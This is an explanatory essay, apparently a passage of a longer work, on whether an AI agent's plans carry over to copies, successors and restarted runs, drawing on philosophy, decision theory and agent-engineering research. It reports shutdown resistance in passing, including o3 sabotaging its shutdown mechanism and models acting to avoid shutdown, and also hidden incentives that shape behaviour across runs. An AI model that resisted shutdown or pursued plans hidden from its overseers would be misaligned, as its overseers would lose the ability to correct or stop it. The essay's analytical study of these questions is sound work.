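Most of these advantages come from resemblance, though, so a close copy has them too. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that predict their own actions along with everything else in the world. Such an agent can use what it knows about itself to predict others built like it, including other AIs from the same base model. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two identical copies each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other, and both do better if both cooperate than if both betray.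 The agent expects its copy to decide as it does, so it cooperates.

An agent's later selves can also have conflicting interests. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* treats an agent at different times as a series of players in a game, and describes a stable pattern in which these players keep punishing one another.

An agent whose process must stop at 10:10 can't leave the work for its future self to finish. The closest substitute is a copy with its memory, which would know about the jumpers. If the only machine for sale can't run the robot's program, the robot has to write down what it wants before it stops, and it won't be there to correct a misunderstanding.

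## Can one plan pass from one agent to another?

A plan can pass from one agent to another if the second can act on the first one's intention as directly as the first would have. In everyday language, people can intend only their own actions, so this sounds impossible. A laundry robot that will be off from 10:10 can arrange for somebody to fold the towels at 10:30, but it can't *intend* to fold them. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought this was only a limit of our vocabulary and proposed a broader term.

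### Intending another agent's action

Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, explains a person's survival by direct psychological relations between earlier and later times. These relations hold between an experience and the later memory of it, between an intention and the act that carries it out, and between different expressions of a lasting character trait. *Psychological connectedness* is the holding of these direct relations, and it comes in degrees. *Psychological continuity* needs only overlapping chains of them. A woman of eighty may remember nothing of being six, but she remembers being fifty, at fifty she remembered being thirty, and so on back to six.

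Parfit borrows a case from the philosopher David Wiggins in which surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a new body. Two people wake up, both with his character and apparent memories of his life. If only one half had been transplanted successfully, most of us would say that he had survived. "How could a double success be a failure?" Parfit asks. But the two people could live at opposite ends of the earth, so it is hard to say they are both him. Parfit concludes that the man's relation to each of them contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, even though he isn't identical to either.

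Before the operation, the man might decide that one of the two will continue his career and the other will try something new. Parfit calls this a *quasi-intention*, because neither of them will be him. A quasi-intention is like an intention, except that the person who acts need not be the person who intended. It is also more than a wish about what somebody else will do. I can't get a stranger to change careers just by intending it, but the man can get one of the two to do so, because that person will wake up with the intention.

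Suppose that at 10:09 the laundry robot copies its program and memory, including a half-finished plan, onto two other machines and then stops. It quasi-intends to fold the towels as the machine in the kitchen and the shirts as the machine in the hall. At 10:10 each machine starts up already set on its share, and nobody has to persuade it. Two agents are now carrying out one plan that neither of them made. If the robot had emailed a cleaning firm instead, somebody there would have had to read the email and decide to comply, so Parfit's direct relation would be missing.

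Parfit adds two conditions in a footnote. The man must be able to tell his successors apart in advance, for example as "the left-hander" and "the right-hander". If the robot's copies can't tell which of them is in the kitchen, both may fold towels. The man must also have reason to believe that neither successor will change his mind. If he is torn between duty and desire, he can't assign duty to one successor and desire to the other, because the one assigned the duty would wake up facing the same dilemma. Likewise, if a robot can't decide between speed and neatness, its two copies won't be able to decide either.

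Plans can also merge. Parfit imagines two people fusing into one. If one intends to visit Venice and the other Padua, the resulting person will intend to visit both. If one always votes Labour and the other always Conservative, the resulting person will be a floating voter. A successor that takes over from two robots at once might inherit both plans where they are compatible and neither where they conflict.

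A plan can disappear over a long line of successors even if the chain back to the original robot is unbroken. If a third robot carries out the second one's quasi-intentions, and the second carried out the first one's, it doesn't follow that the third carries out the first one's. Parfit describes imaginary beings that reproduce by dividing. Each is as close to its immediate offspring as we are to ourselves tomorrow, but it may have no direct connection to a remote descendant.

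Parfit reported in 1976 that David Lewis counted the people in the division case differently, as two people who had existed all along and shared their early stages. On this count, no plan passes from one robot to another at 10:10, because two robots had been sharing a body and each now carries out a plan that was always its own. Everything that happens in the kitchen and the hall is the same on both counts. Parfit had already remarked in 1971 that nobody thinks "Is it the same machine?" must have an answer in every case, so the choice between the two counts may matter even less for robots than for people.

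A more serious objection is that intention can't be separated from identity as easily as memory can. *Intentions and Personal Identity* (2005) points out that if you learned that one of your memories came from somebody else's brain, the memory would still seem the same. But a woman who intends to go to the theatre tomorrow evening can't go on intending to go once she learns that she will be executed at dawn. If intending something requires believing that *you* will be there to do it, then intention presupposes identity over time and can't help to explain it. An agent that knows its expiration date is in the same position whenever it thinks about the day after that date.

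A defender of Parfit could reply that she gives up the intention because she thinks nobody will go to the theatre as a result of it. If she expected a duplicate to wake at noon with all her intentions, it is less obvious that she would have to give this one up. Even on this reply, the robot has to expect its successors to start up with the plan. If it has no idea whether they will, it can only hope that the plan continues.

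### What a successor has to do to hold the plan

Parfit describes how an intention might pass from one agent to another but says little about what a plan is for. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of larger plans, which are usually partial, and argues that these plans organise what we do over time and with other people. Someone who decides on Monday to drive to the coast on Saturday still has to choose a route, but she already has a reason to turn down an invitation to lunch that day.

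Plans also save effort. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) outlined the reasoning component of an artificial agent with limited computing power, whose plans limit how much more reasoning it has to do. *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) lists three norms for such plans: they should be consistent, come to include the means to their ends, and be stable over time.

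Suppose guests are arriving at two o'clock, and the laundry robot plans to have clean towels on the guest bed by noon. It stops at 10:10 and leaves a new robot a written copy of the plan. The towels turn out to be damp, which the plan doesn't mention. A new robot that can only follow the steps will put damp towels on the bed. Another might work out how to dry them by noon without using the socket that the plan reserves for the iron. This second robot treats the plan as Bratman describes. It accepts what the old robot settled, looks for the missing means, and rules out any that conflict with the rest of the plan.

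If the guests cancel, the old robot would drop the noon deadline, which was there only because of them. A successor that knows only the steps will still rush to finish by noon. To revise the plan as the old robot would have, the successor needs the reasons as well as the steps, as in "by noon, because guests arrive at two".

A successor can also be too ready to revise. One that reconsiders every few minutes whether to do laundry at all may still fold every towel, but it is treating the plan as a suggestion, so the plan saves it no reasoning. To hold the plan, a successor must treat it as settled, fill in what it leaves open, and reconsider it for the reasons that would have led the agent that made it to do so. A successor that does all this is continuing the planning rather than just following the steps of a stored plan.

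Like the heating company that kept a room at 20°C for money, the successor doesn't have to share the original goal. A cleaner who only wants his fee can fill in the robot's plan and revise it for the robot's reasons.

*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) disputes Bratman's claims that forming an intention comes before planning and ends deliberation, and that it switches the agent from reasoning about ends to reasoning about means. The paper argues that reinforcement learning, in which agents make choices and observe the outcomes, casts doubt on both claims. If the paper is right about the laundry robot, the robot's ends may never have been settled. The robot would hand over its current estimates of what was worth doing, and its successor would keep adjusting them. The criticism applies less to a robot that writes out a plan and then works from it.

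### Does acting make them one agent?

So far we have treated the old robot and the new one as two agents, with a plan passing between them. *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (Korsgaard, 1989) offers a way to see them as one. Korsgaard starts with what makes you one agent at a single moment. If the two halves of your brain disagreed and each sent its own orders to your limbs, neither would get anything done. They have to agree because you have to act and have only one body. When you deliberate, you also think of yourself as something over and above your desires that chooses which of them to act on. In her view, these practical facts make you one agent, and this requires no deeper fact about a soul or self.

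The same reasoning applies over time. Careers and friendships take years, so when you choose one, you already identify with the person who will be carrying it on later. Korsgaard reverses the usual view that we lead one life because we are one person: "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead."

Agents can therefore come in different sizes. Citizens who share a territory become a state when they adopt a way of making decisions together, and two people who can communicate may become a single agent for one activity. Korsgaard discusses a society imagined by Thomas Nagel, in which everyone over thirty is replaced each year by a replica. She would count each series of replicas as one person, because it could carry out long plans and keep up relationships. She wouldn't count several copies living at once as one person, because they wouldn't necessarily lead a common life.

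On this view, if the new robot takes up the old one's project, the two may be one agent, in which case the plan hasn't passed from one agent to another. Whether two successors form one agent depends on how well they cooperate. The kitchen robot and the hall robot can form one agent if they divide up the laundry and have a way to settle disputes, but they are two agents if they fight over the iron.

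Who makes the changes also matters. Korsgaard thinks that you can remain the same person through drastic changes if you bring them about yourself, but not if wholly external forces impose them. By this standard, a very different successor designed by the old robot might continue its agency better than a near-copy altered by the manufacturer.

Korsgaard's argument is harder to apply to software than to people. People have to reach agreement with themselves because each has only one body, and she accepts that other technology might make something else the basic unit of action. A program that can run on a thousand machines doesn't face the same pressure. She is also writing about agents who see themselves as choosing between reasons, and the laundry robot may have no conception of itself.

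By contrast, *time-slice rationality*, which Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss defended separately in 2015, holds that what it is rational for you to do now depends only on your current mental states. Hedden adds that your beliefs about your own past or future attitudes should play the same role as your beliefs about other people's. On this view, when the new robot reads "shirts before towels", it should give the note as much weight as it would give any equally well-informed source, whether the writer was its earlier self or a machine from another maker.

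Cases like Parfit's division partly motivate Hedden's approach. If people had a special duty to keep their own past plans, each person who woke from the operation would have to find out whether he was the original before he knew what to do, and there may be no answer. Hedden's approach lets him decide based on what he now believes and wants.

The disagreement with Bratman is about stability. Suppose starting with the shirts is as good as starting with the towels, and the old robot chose the shirts. Under Bratman's norm, a successor that holds the plan shouldn't switch without a reason. For a time-slice theorist, the fact that somebody chose the shirts is not itself a reason to stay with them, though the effects of that choice may be. If the iron is already hot, switching to towels wastes electricity, and the successor knows this now. The two views will often lead to the same action, and are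 most likely to differ when switching has no downside.

### Which AI did it?

A court may need to know how many agents there are before it can hold anyone responsible, whereas Parfit can leave the number undecided. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an AI assistant that offers to speed up a home internet connection. It starts seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. By then some of the models no longer exist, and nobody can say which one authorised the change.

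Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which traces an AI's action to a human who can answer for it, from "thick" identification, which sorts the AIs themselves into lasting agents with coherent goals. They think the law needs both. If an employee murders people, it may be right to hold the employer liable, but it would be perverse if the law could never punish the employee. Similarly, even a careful owner can't foresee or check every decision an AI makes, so the law needs a way to give the AI itself a reason to behave.

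They compare the problem to identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If the twins are happy as long as *either* gets what she wants, the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both, because otherwise Anna will confess to everything while Betty keeps offending.

We can therefore count AIs by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires that work together to produce action. This test concerns behaviour, so the AIs don't have to be conscious. The location of the hardware doesn't matter either, since a single conversation with a language model may move between chips in several data centres.

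An expiration date makes it especially important for an AI's objective to count its successor's work correctly. Suppose the laundry robot can gain 2 units before 10:10 by taking the flatmate's detergent without asking, but a court would respond by preventing its successor from doing 5 units of folding. If the robot's objective counts the successor's work in full, taking the detergent would lose 3 units overall, so the robot leaves it alone. If its terminal value is zero, the robot takes the detergent, because the court would act only after the robot had stopped, and its objective doesn't count what happens to the successor.

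Gradual replacement is a hard case for the psychological continuity test. Arbel and colleagues describe an AI agent that begins with one model and over time receives new weights (the numbers that training produces), a changed system prompt and new conversations, until nothing original is left. At every step, its beliefs and desires may barely change. Psychological continuity alone doesn't settle how much change an agent can survive, so a court can't use it alone to set the date on which the old agent's liabilities should end. Copying raises a similar problem because a developer can copy just the weights, the weights and the prompt, or the whole conversation so far, and two copies may each share a different part of the original's psychology.

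Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid these questions with a legal entity called an "A-corp". Humans would own it, AIs would run it, and it could hold money and computing power and be sued. Like an ordinary company, it would last even if every part of it changed. An AI manager that gave control to an AI with different goals would risk losing those resources, so managers would have an incentive to share control only with AIs that shared their goals. A-corps that chose badly would tend to run out of money. The proposal requires managers to judge which AIs share their goals, and Arbel and colleagues warn that two AIs may behave alike while pursuing different ones.

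### Model, instance or conversation

At least three things could be what lasts in a language model. The *model* is the set of weights, an *instance* is one running copy of it, and a *thread* is a single conversation with its history. Arbel and colleagues argue that the agent is whichever of these has the goals. If every instance of a model has the same goals, ending one conversation barely counts as a shutdown, because other instances will keep pursuing them. But if each thread has its own goals, ending a thread ends an agent.

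They apply this to the AI company Anthropic's November 2025 commitment to preserve its models' weights, made partly because some models had acted to avoid shutdown. The commitment can reassure an agent only if what Anthropic preserves has the same goals as that agent. An agent that exists only in one thread may gain nothing from it.

Whether a plan can pass to another agent depends largely on whether its goal is *indexical*, meaning that only this particular agent can achieve it. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend does it. The laundry robot that counted only the folding done by its old body had an indexical goal, so no copy could achieve it for the robot.

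Experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, give some indirect evidence. In July 2025 it reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model resisted less when its instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". When researchers told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, those that already resisted did so more. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. But either statement could have caused the increase, and the prompt left unclear whether a "copy" meant the weights or the conversation.

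The thread is often the better candidate for what carries a plan. If a user and a chatbot spend an hour planning a kitchen, the choice of tiles is in that thread, and other threads on the same weights have no record of it. In Parfit's terms, memory and intention connect the parts of a thread, while character may connect all the instances of the model. A developer who moves the thread to a new model may therefore keep the plan and lose some of the character. One can ask the new instance what its plan is, which is how the persistence score in *Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) works. However, the instance might recite a plan without holding it.

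### The same goal without the memories

Suppose the laundry robot stops at 10:10 and a new one starts a minute later. The new robot has a direct copy of the old one's goal of keeping the household's laundry folded, but none of its memories. It doesn't know about the plan, the guests or the towels.

For Parfit, the lasting goal is one direct connection between the old robot and the new one, but the connections of memory and intention are missing. The old robot therefore survives only to a small degree, and its plan doesn't pass to the new one. Parfit (1982) argued that a person stripped of all such connections would be unable to act, make plans or think. The new robot can do these things once it starts forming its own memories and intentions, but any plan it then makes will be new.

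On Bratman's account, the plan is missing too, because a goal leaves open the questions that the plan had settled. If the new robot decides to put towels on the guest bed by noon, it has reached the same plan independently. If it instead finds a written copy of the plan at 10:15, with the reasons included, it can adopt the plan and hold it from then on, even though it still remembers nothing.

Memory matters less to Korsgaard, who treats it as one way of knowing what happened and warns against thinking of amnesia as a door that shuts off part of the self. For two robots to count as one agent, she would need them to share an activity. She notes that when one half of a divided brain turns the neck to look at something, the other half feels the tug and looks too. Half-sorted piles of laundry might coordinate the robots in a similar way. If the new robot sees from the piles what the old one was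 doing and carries on from there, they could be one agent with one project. If it tips everything back into the basket and starts again, the robots still share a goal, but that isn't enough to make them one agent.

A time-slice theorist would say that the new robot can rationally ignore a plan it has never heard of. On this view, the robot should treat the piles as evidence of what somebody thought was worth doing, and it wouldn't have to give them any more weight if it learned that it had been the one who thought so.

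Under Arbel and colleagues' test, the shared goal could be enough to count the robots as one agent for liability, as long as the old robot's only goal was for the laundry to get folded, no matter which robot folded it. The old robot would then have had reason to avoid any damage that a court might penalise the new one for. If its goal was to do the folding itself, a penalty on the new robot wouldn't have deterred it, and the court should treat them as two agents.

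## Is a restarted system the same agent acting?

Suppose the laundry robot stops at 10:10 and someone restarts it at 10:30. If it still has its memory, it can carry on with the towels. If someone has wiped its memory, it is much like a new robot that has the old one's goal but doesn't know its plan. But two runs of the same program work out what to do in the same way, which two robots with the same goal may not. This can be enough for the two runs to act on one plan even if no information passes between them.

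### Pauses and final stops

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent and its environment interact forever. Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, calls such agents "eternal" and asks what a stop for repairs would be like for one. If the agent's last observation comes at 10:10 and its next at 10:30, the world seems to jump. Majeed compares this to a coma, after which a person can infer from what they saw before and after that they missed something. An agent with enough of these gaps in its history can learn to reason about them. It can't reason in the same way about a permanent stop, because in the formalism every stop ends with another observation. Majeed suggests adding a special "terminated" observation that repeats forever, but the agent would still need either past experience of it or a strong enough prior belief in it.

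Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found that one well-known formal agent already has a concept of death. AIXI, an idealised agent, uses models whose probabilities may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing part as the probability that the agent dies:

$$L(h,a)=1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h,a)$$

Here *h* is the history so far, *a* is the agent's next action, and ν is a model that assigns a probability to each possible next observation *e*. If the model assigns 0.7 to seeing a folded shirt and 0.2 to seeing an unfolded one, the remaining 0.1 is the probability that the agent never sees anything again.

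Martin and colleagues prove that dying in this sense is worth as much to the agent as entering a state that gives zero reward forever. The agent therefore values death at zero, although nobody specified that value. Whether zero is good or bad depends on the other rewards. A robot that expects 0.6 units for each of its next ten steps would lose 6 by dying. Subtracting 1 from every reward would change none of the agent's choices in the usual setting, where the probabilities add up to 1. But here the robot would then expect −4 from staying on and 0 from dying, so it would prefer to die. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so. They add that a suicidal agent would also be a safety risk.

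Each restart also makes such an agent more confident that stops are safe, even if they aren't. Suppose the robot starts out giving 50% probability to a risky hypothesis, that each stop has a 10% chance of being final, and 50% to a safe one, that no stop is ever final. Its belief in the risky hypothesis falls to about 11% after 20 restarts and about 0.5% after 50. Only a final stop would count as evidence for the risky hypothesis, and the robot can never observe one. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying goes to zero along the path it actually takes, whatever the real chance is. It may still believe that actions it never takes, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

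No one can build AIXI, and Martin and colleagues warn that real agents may behave differently. But any agent that learns about stops only from its own restarts has the same gap in its evidence. If people have switched a robot back on every morning for a year, it has experienced only temporary stops. It would need another source of information to know that no one will restart it after tonight's expiration date.

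### The absent-minded driver

A robot whose memory is blank may not know that it has run before. Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) describes a driver in this position. He is planning his trip home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

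A laundry robot could face the same problem. A timer switches it on after the dryer has run for twenty minutes, and again after forty if the dryer is still going. Each time, the robot starts with a blank memory and no clock, and must either take the clothes out or leave them in. If it takes them out after twenty minutes, they are damp (0). If it takes them out after forty, they are perfect (4). If it leaves them in both times, they shrink (1).

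If the driver has to make a definite choice, he can never get home. "Always exit" gives 0, and "always continue" gives 1. But he can also leave it to chance. If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, his expected payoff is

$$V(p)=0\cdot(1-p)+4p(1-p)+1\cdot p^2=4p-3p^2$$

Tossing a coin gives 1.25. The best he can do is to continue with probability 2/3, which gives 4/3.

Now he reaches an exit and thinks again. If he took this trip many times using that plan, he would reach the second exit two thirds as often as the first. So the probability that this is the first exit is 1/(1 + 2/3), or 0.6. He considers switching to a new probability *p* from here on, for this exit and any later one:

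$$0.6\,(4p-3p^2)+0.4\,\big(4(1-p)+p\big)$$

This is highest when *p* is 1/3. Nothing unexpected has happened, and he still wants the same things, but he now seems to have a reason to change his plan.

| Chance of continuing | Value when planning in the bar | Value at an exit, if he switches to it there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gain from 1.6 to 1.8 disappears if he reasons this way at every exit, because he would then use 1/3 from the first exit on, which is worth only 1. The calculation gave him a 40% chance of being at the second exit because it assumed he had followed the old plan at the first.

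The problem is starker if he can't randomize. His best plan is to continue, so when he reaches an exit he thinks it equally likely to be either one. Exiting is then worth 2 on average, more than he would get by continuing to the motel. But if his plan is to exit whenever he reaches one, he must be at the first exit, so he should continue. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that this reasoning is circular.

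Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, agree that planning in the bar and acting at an exit involve different considerations, but they deny that there is a paradox. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, quote their main argument: when the driver is at one exit, "he can determine the action only there", and whatever he concludes at one exit he would also conclude at the other. He should therefore take his behaviour at the other exit as fixed. If he continues there with probability *q*, then raising his chance of continuing here changes his expected payoff at a rate of

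$$\frac{4-6q}{1+q}$$

This is zero when *q* is 2/3. If he is following the best plan, every choice at this exit is worth 1.6 to him, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. If *q* were lower, he would want to continue for certain, and if it were higher, he would want to exit for certain, so he would depart from any other plan.

The forum post *absentminded driver* raises a difficulty with this answer. A driver who is indifferent between all his options has no particular reason to continue with probability 2/3. If he settled the tie by always exiting, he would leave at the first exit and get 0. The answer shows that he can stick to the best plan, but not how he would find it if he hadn't already chosen it in the bar.

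Piccione and Rubinstein were not convinced either. They asked what "mysterious psychic process" would lead the driver to treat a change of mind as a single event when he will soon be in identical circumstances. They also described a version that fits software better. At each exit, a program calculates what to do, and the driver can either accept its answer or replace the program with one that continues with some fixed probability from then on. The replacement would also run at the next exit, so he can't treat his behaviour there as fixed. If the program's answer is to continue with probability 2/3, and he believes that he accepted it at any earlier exit, a replacement with any probability between 0 and 2/3 looks better to him.

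In a related approach credited to the economist Barton Lipman, the driver assumes that he will follow whatever strategy he picks now at any later exit too. Under this assumption, the only strategy he would never want to change is to exit with probability 5/9, which has an expected value of about 1.19, less than that of the original plan. So a robot that can rewrite its own program between restarts may do better by committing not to reconsider.

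### One program, one decision

Under *functional decision theory*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, an agent treats its choice as the output of a calculation and asks which output would have the best results everywhere that calculation takes place. The robot's program does the same calculation in both runs, twenty minutes apart, because it has the same information each time. If one run outputs "leave the clothes in with probability 2/3", so does the other. The robot therefore has one thing to decide, the value of *p*, and 4*p* − 3*p*² is highest at 2/3. The tie doesn't arise, because the robot never holds one run fixed while it varies the other.

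Updateless decision theory gives the same answer. The robot makes only one kind of observation, a running dryer, so it chooses a single response in advance. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* describes the two choices as logically correlated only because the driver's memory is imperfect.

The main question is whether it makes sense to choose for a run that you can't affect. Aumann, Hart and Perry wrote that the driver would need wizardry to control what he does at the other exit. A functional decision theorist can agree that nothing travels from one exit to the other. If you type the same sum into two calculators, neither controls the other, but knowing what one will show tells you what the other will show. Both sides recommend the same plan in this problem, but they disagree about why the driver should follow it.

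Other researchers have described the same structure without taking a side on decision theory. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) separates forgetful agents, which have a different decision rule for each decision, from absent-minded ones, which use one rule for several decisions. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) finds that in a bargaining game, an absent-minded player behaves like one who chooses a single rule in advance and applies it throughout. An example is a union committee whose standing mandate lists the offers it may accept at any stage of the talks. Piccione and Rubinstein mention an interpretation from 1957 in which the "driver" is a whole organisation. Its members share interests but can't tell each other what they have done, so they all get the same simple instructions.

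A plan can therefore span several restarts without any message between runs, because each run works out again that it should leave the clothes in two times out of three. The plan can also adapt. Suppose the owner buys shrink-resistant clothes, so that leaving them in both times is worth 3 instead of 1, and each run can see this from the labels. Both runs will then switch to the new best plan, which is to leave the clothes in every time. A committee with a fixed mandate couldn't do that. In the terms used for the heated room, the mandate is a stored plan, while the robot's runs are continued planning, even though the robot was off for most of the time.

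Runs like these can coordinate only on what they can all work out or see. If the robot discovers in the first run that the dryer is faulty, that discovery is lost by the second. The robot also can't use a plan that gives the two runs different jobs, even when such a plan would do better. Piccione and Rubinstein discuss a version in which different agents make the driver's two decisions, and either agent may come first. If one always exits and the other always continues, they get 4 in the right order and 0 in the wrong one, each half the time. The average of 2 is more than the single driver can achieve. So two distinguishable successors may be able to carry out a plan that a restarted agent without memory can't.

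Such a robot also has trouble with an expiration date. Because it has no clock and no memory, it can't tell a run at 10:05 from a run at 10:30, so it will do the same thing in both. Its program can include an instruction to stop folding at 10:10, but something outside the program has to supply the time.

### Restarts with notes

Piccione and Rubinstein assume that the driver has no device to help him keep track of the exits. If he could tie a string around his finger at the first exit, he would know to leave at the second, and the value of the trip would rise from 4/3 to 4.

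Developers now give language-model agents something similar. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task fills the window, the software around the model *compacts* the conversation by summarising or deleting older parts. For the model, this is like a partial restart mid-task. The UK AI Security Institute's documentation page *Deep Agent* describes how Inspect, the institute's software for testing models, handles this. The agent has a memory tool for saving results and findings so that they survive compaction. It is instructed to check this memory for earlier progress when it starts work, and to save anything important before compaction. It also keeps a list of steps and marks each as pending, in progress or completed.

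The agent can pass parts of the job to subagents. By default, a subagent starts with a fresh conversation that contains only its task, and it returns only a summary. In another mode, called forking, the subagent inherits the whole conversation so far, including the parent agent's reasons for the request.

A restarted agent keeps only the information that the earlier run judged worth saving. Suppose the laundry robot's file says "towels: in progress" and "shirts: done". The restarted robot can avoid folding the shirts again, but the file doesn't show whether the towels are in the dryer or still wet in the basket. The robot also loses anything the earlier run noticed but didn't recognize as important, such as a burning smell from the iron.

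Researchers have put people in a similar position, in relays where each person had a few minutes to continue a stranger's work. Each person has to understand what the last one was doing before adding anything, so with shorter turns, handovers take up a larger share of the total time. If a robot runs for ten minutes at a time and spends two minutes reading its notes and one writing new ones, handovers take 30% of its time. If it ran for an hour at a time, they would take 5%.

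Notes don't always help a language model. UK AISI recommends a note-taking agent for long tasks with several phases, but on shorter tests that were still difficult, it saw no difference in performance between this agent and a simpler one. It advises developers to compare the two before choosing.

The file by itself is only a stored plan. But the default instructions in Inspect tell the agent to keep going until the task is fully resolved, and to diagnose failures and try different approaches. When a model with those instructions reads the file, the planning continues from where it stopped. If the file outlasts an expiration date, any later run that opens it may pick up the old plan, even one started for another purpose.

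### Keeping an agent while replacing its parts

A long-running agent may change its model and its computer and lose parts of its conversation. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) proposes a way to decide when it is still the same agent. The paper defines the lasting part of an agent as its identity record, its memory (including unfinished work), and its "body", meaning its code, prompts, tools and policies. The language model, the software that runs it, the computer, and the chat accounts through which people reach the agent are all replaceable. This definition distinguishes several events that people often group together as restarting or copying.

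| Operation | Example with the laundry robot | Result under the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | Its process crashes and starts again on the same machine | Same agent |
| Resume | It reopens a half-finished folding task | Same agent, if it reloads the same identity, memory and body |
| Migrate | It moves to a new computer or a different language model | Same agent, once it passes a set of checks |
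| Evolve | Its developers make an approved change to its code | Same line, new version of the body |
| Update identity | An authorised person changes its recorded name or values | Same line, new version of the identity |
| Replicate | Two machines start from the same saved state | Shared history, but only one can be the sole continuation |
| Descend | Somebody sets up a separate agent based on it | New agent with its own identity and private memory |

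A name or serial number isn't enough to identify an agent, because the agent can be copied. If someone copies the robot's files to two computers, both copies will have the same number and memories, and both will say they are the original. Zhao and Zhao therefore add *authority*, the permission to carry on as that agent. In a migration, the old system stops taking on work and the software raises a counter, so anything the old system tries afterwards has an out-of-date number and is rejected. The software then saves the agent's state, checks it, connects the new model or machine, and loads the saved state. The new system receives authority and resumes the same tasks only after a final check.

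This scheme differs from the psychological test that Parfit's account suggests, because it counts only the authorised copy as the original's continuation, even if another copy is equally connected to the original. Zhao and Zhao also don't rely on the agent's own answer as proof of its identity, because a freshly started agent may give the name of its model or its chat account when asked who it is.

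The researchers tested the scheme on Enoch, their own open-source software. One established agent moved from a laptop to a desktop and back, then from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, and finally from Slack to Telegram. It kept its identity record, memory, code version and the identifiers of 22 past tasks. In another test, an agent on a laptop put four records into a standard form, saved the result and stopped. A desktop loaded the saved file, checked it and added up the totals correctly, and the laptop then blocked an attempt to restart the exported task.

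A third study moved agents from Codex to another system, Muse, and back. All five ordinary round trips succeeded on the first attempt, and so did five comparison runs that stayed on one system. In one other case, Zhao and Zhao killed the process that was waiting for Muse to reply. A new process recovered the saved work and finished the task once, and the software rejected a late reply to the old request.

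These tests support only the narrow claim that saved state and unfinished tasks can survive a change of model or machine. The tasks were simple sums that needed no tools, a human operator supervised the Muse study, and all the tests used versions of one program. Zhao and Zhao don't claim that the agent behaves the same way after a change of model. The rule that only one copy has authority depends on people and software following it. It can't stop a stray copy that still has working passwords, so somebody would have to cancel the passwords or the outside service would have to reject the copy.

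The scheme settles who the agent is without settling what it should be doing. Because unfinished work counts as part of memory, a correct restart brings the old tasks back with it. An owner who wants to keep the robot but drop the laundry plan has to clear its task list as well as give it new instructions. Zhao and Zhao themselves warn that the continuity of an agent doesn't make every goal it remembers safe or authorised. (Whether the plan survives a human decision to restart is a separate problem.)

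### Benefits for the next run that no run planned

One run can also prepare for the next without a shared plan, a note, or any concern for what happens after it stops. Suppose a developer trains laundry robots in shifts, with each robot trained to count only the folding in its own shift. A robot folds 10 units per shift. If it sorts the baskets at the end of the shift, it folds 1 unit less, but the next shift folds 3 more. A robot that cares only about its own shift shouldn't sort.

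But suppose the developer leaves each program in one laundry room for five shifts, adds up its scores, and copies the best program over the others. A program that never sorts gets a total of 50. A program that always sorts gets 9 in the first shift and 12 in each of the other four, for a total of 57, so the developer keeps that one. Its behaviour benefits later shifts because the developer selected programs by their total over all five, even though the training within each shift rewarded only that shift's results.

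In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed that this can happen. They gave simple learning agents an action that lowered their immediate reward and raised the reward at the next step. The agents' objective counted only the immediate reward, so they should have avoided the action. But when an outer process repeatedly replaced the worse agents in a group with copies of the better ones, the agents could learn to take it. One remedy was to keep moving the agents between environments. In the laundry example, the benefit of sorting would then usually go to some other program. A program that sorts would score about 1 unit less per shift than one that doesn't, so the developer would stop selecting for sorting.

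Later work, including the 2024 argument about repeatedly retrained video recommenders, suggests that the problem isn't limited to this kind of selection. If a household robot restarts every morning with a blank memory, but its maker keeps whichever version has the best monthly record, the robot may come to behave in ways that improve results over the whole month. Searching its files or memory for a plan wouldn't reveal this, because the robot didn't make one during any run.

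## Does the plan end when people take control back?

People end an agent's plan when they decide for themselves what happens next, but they can take back control without doing that. Suppose the laundry robot stops at 10:10 with half the towels folded, and at 10:30 its owner restarts it and tells it to fold the rest. She may have thought about what she wanted and chosen the towels, or she may have pressed the button out of habit or because the robot left a note falsely saying that guests were coming. Whether the original plan ended depends on how she made the decision, since the folding looks the same in each case.

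### The intervening act

In 1996 a man living in a hostel prepared a syringe of heroin and gave it to another resident, Marco Bosque, who injected himself and died. In 2007 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the supplier hadn't caused the death. Bosque had a choice and knew what he was doing, so the injection was his own act. *Causing trouble* (2007), a commentary on the case, calls his choice a *novus actus interveniens*, Latin for a new intervening act.

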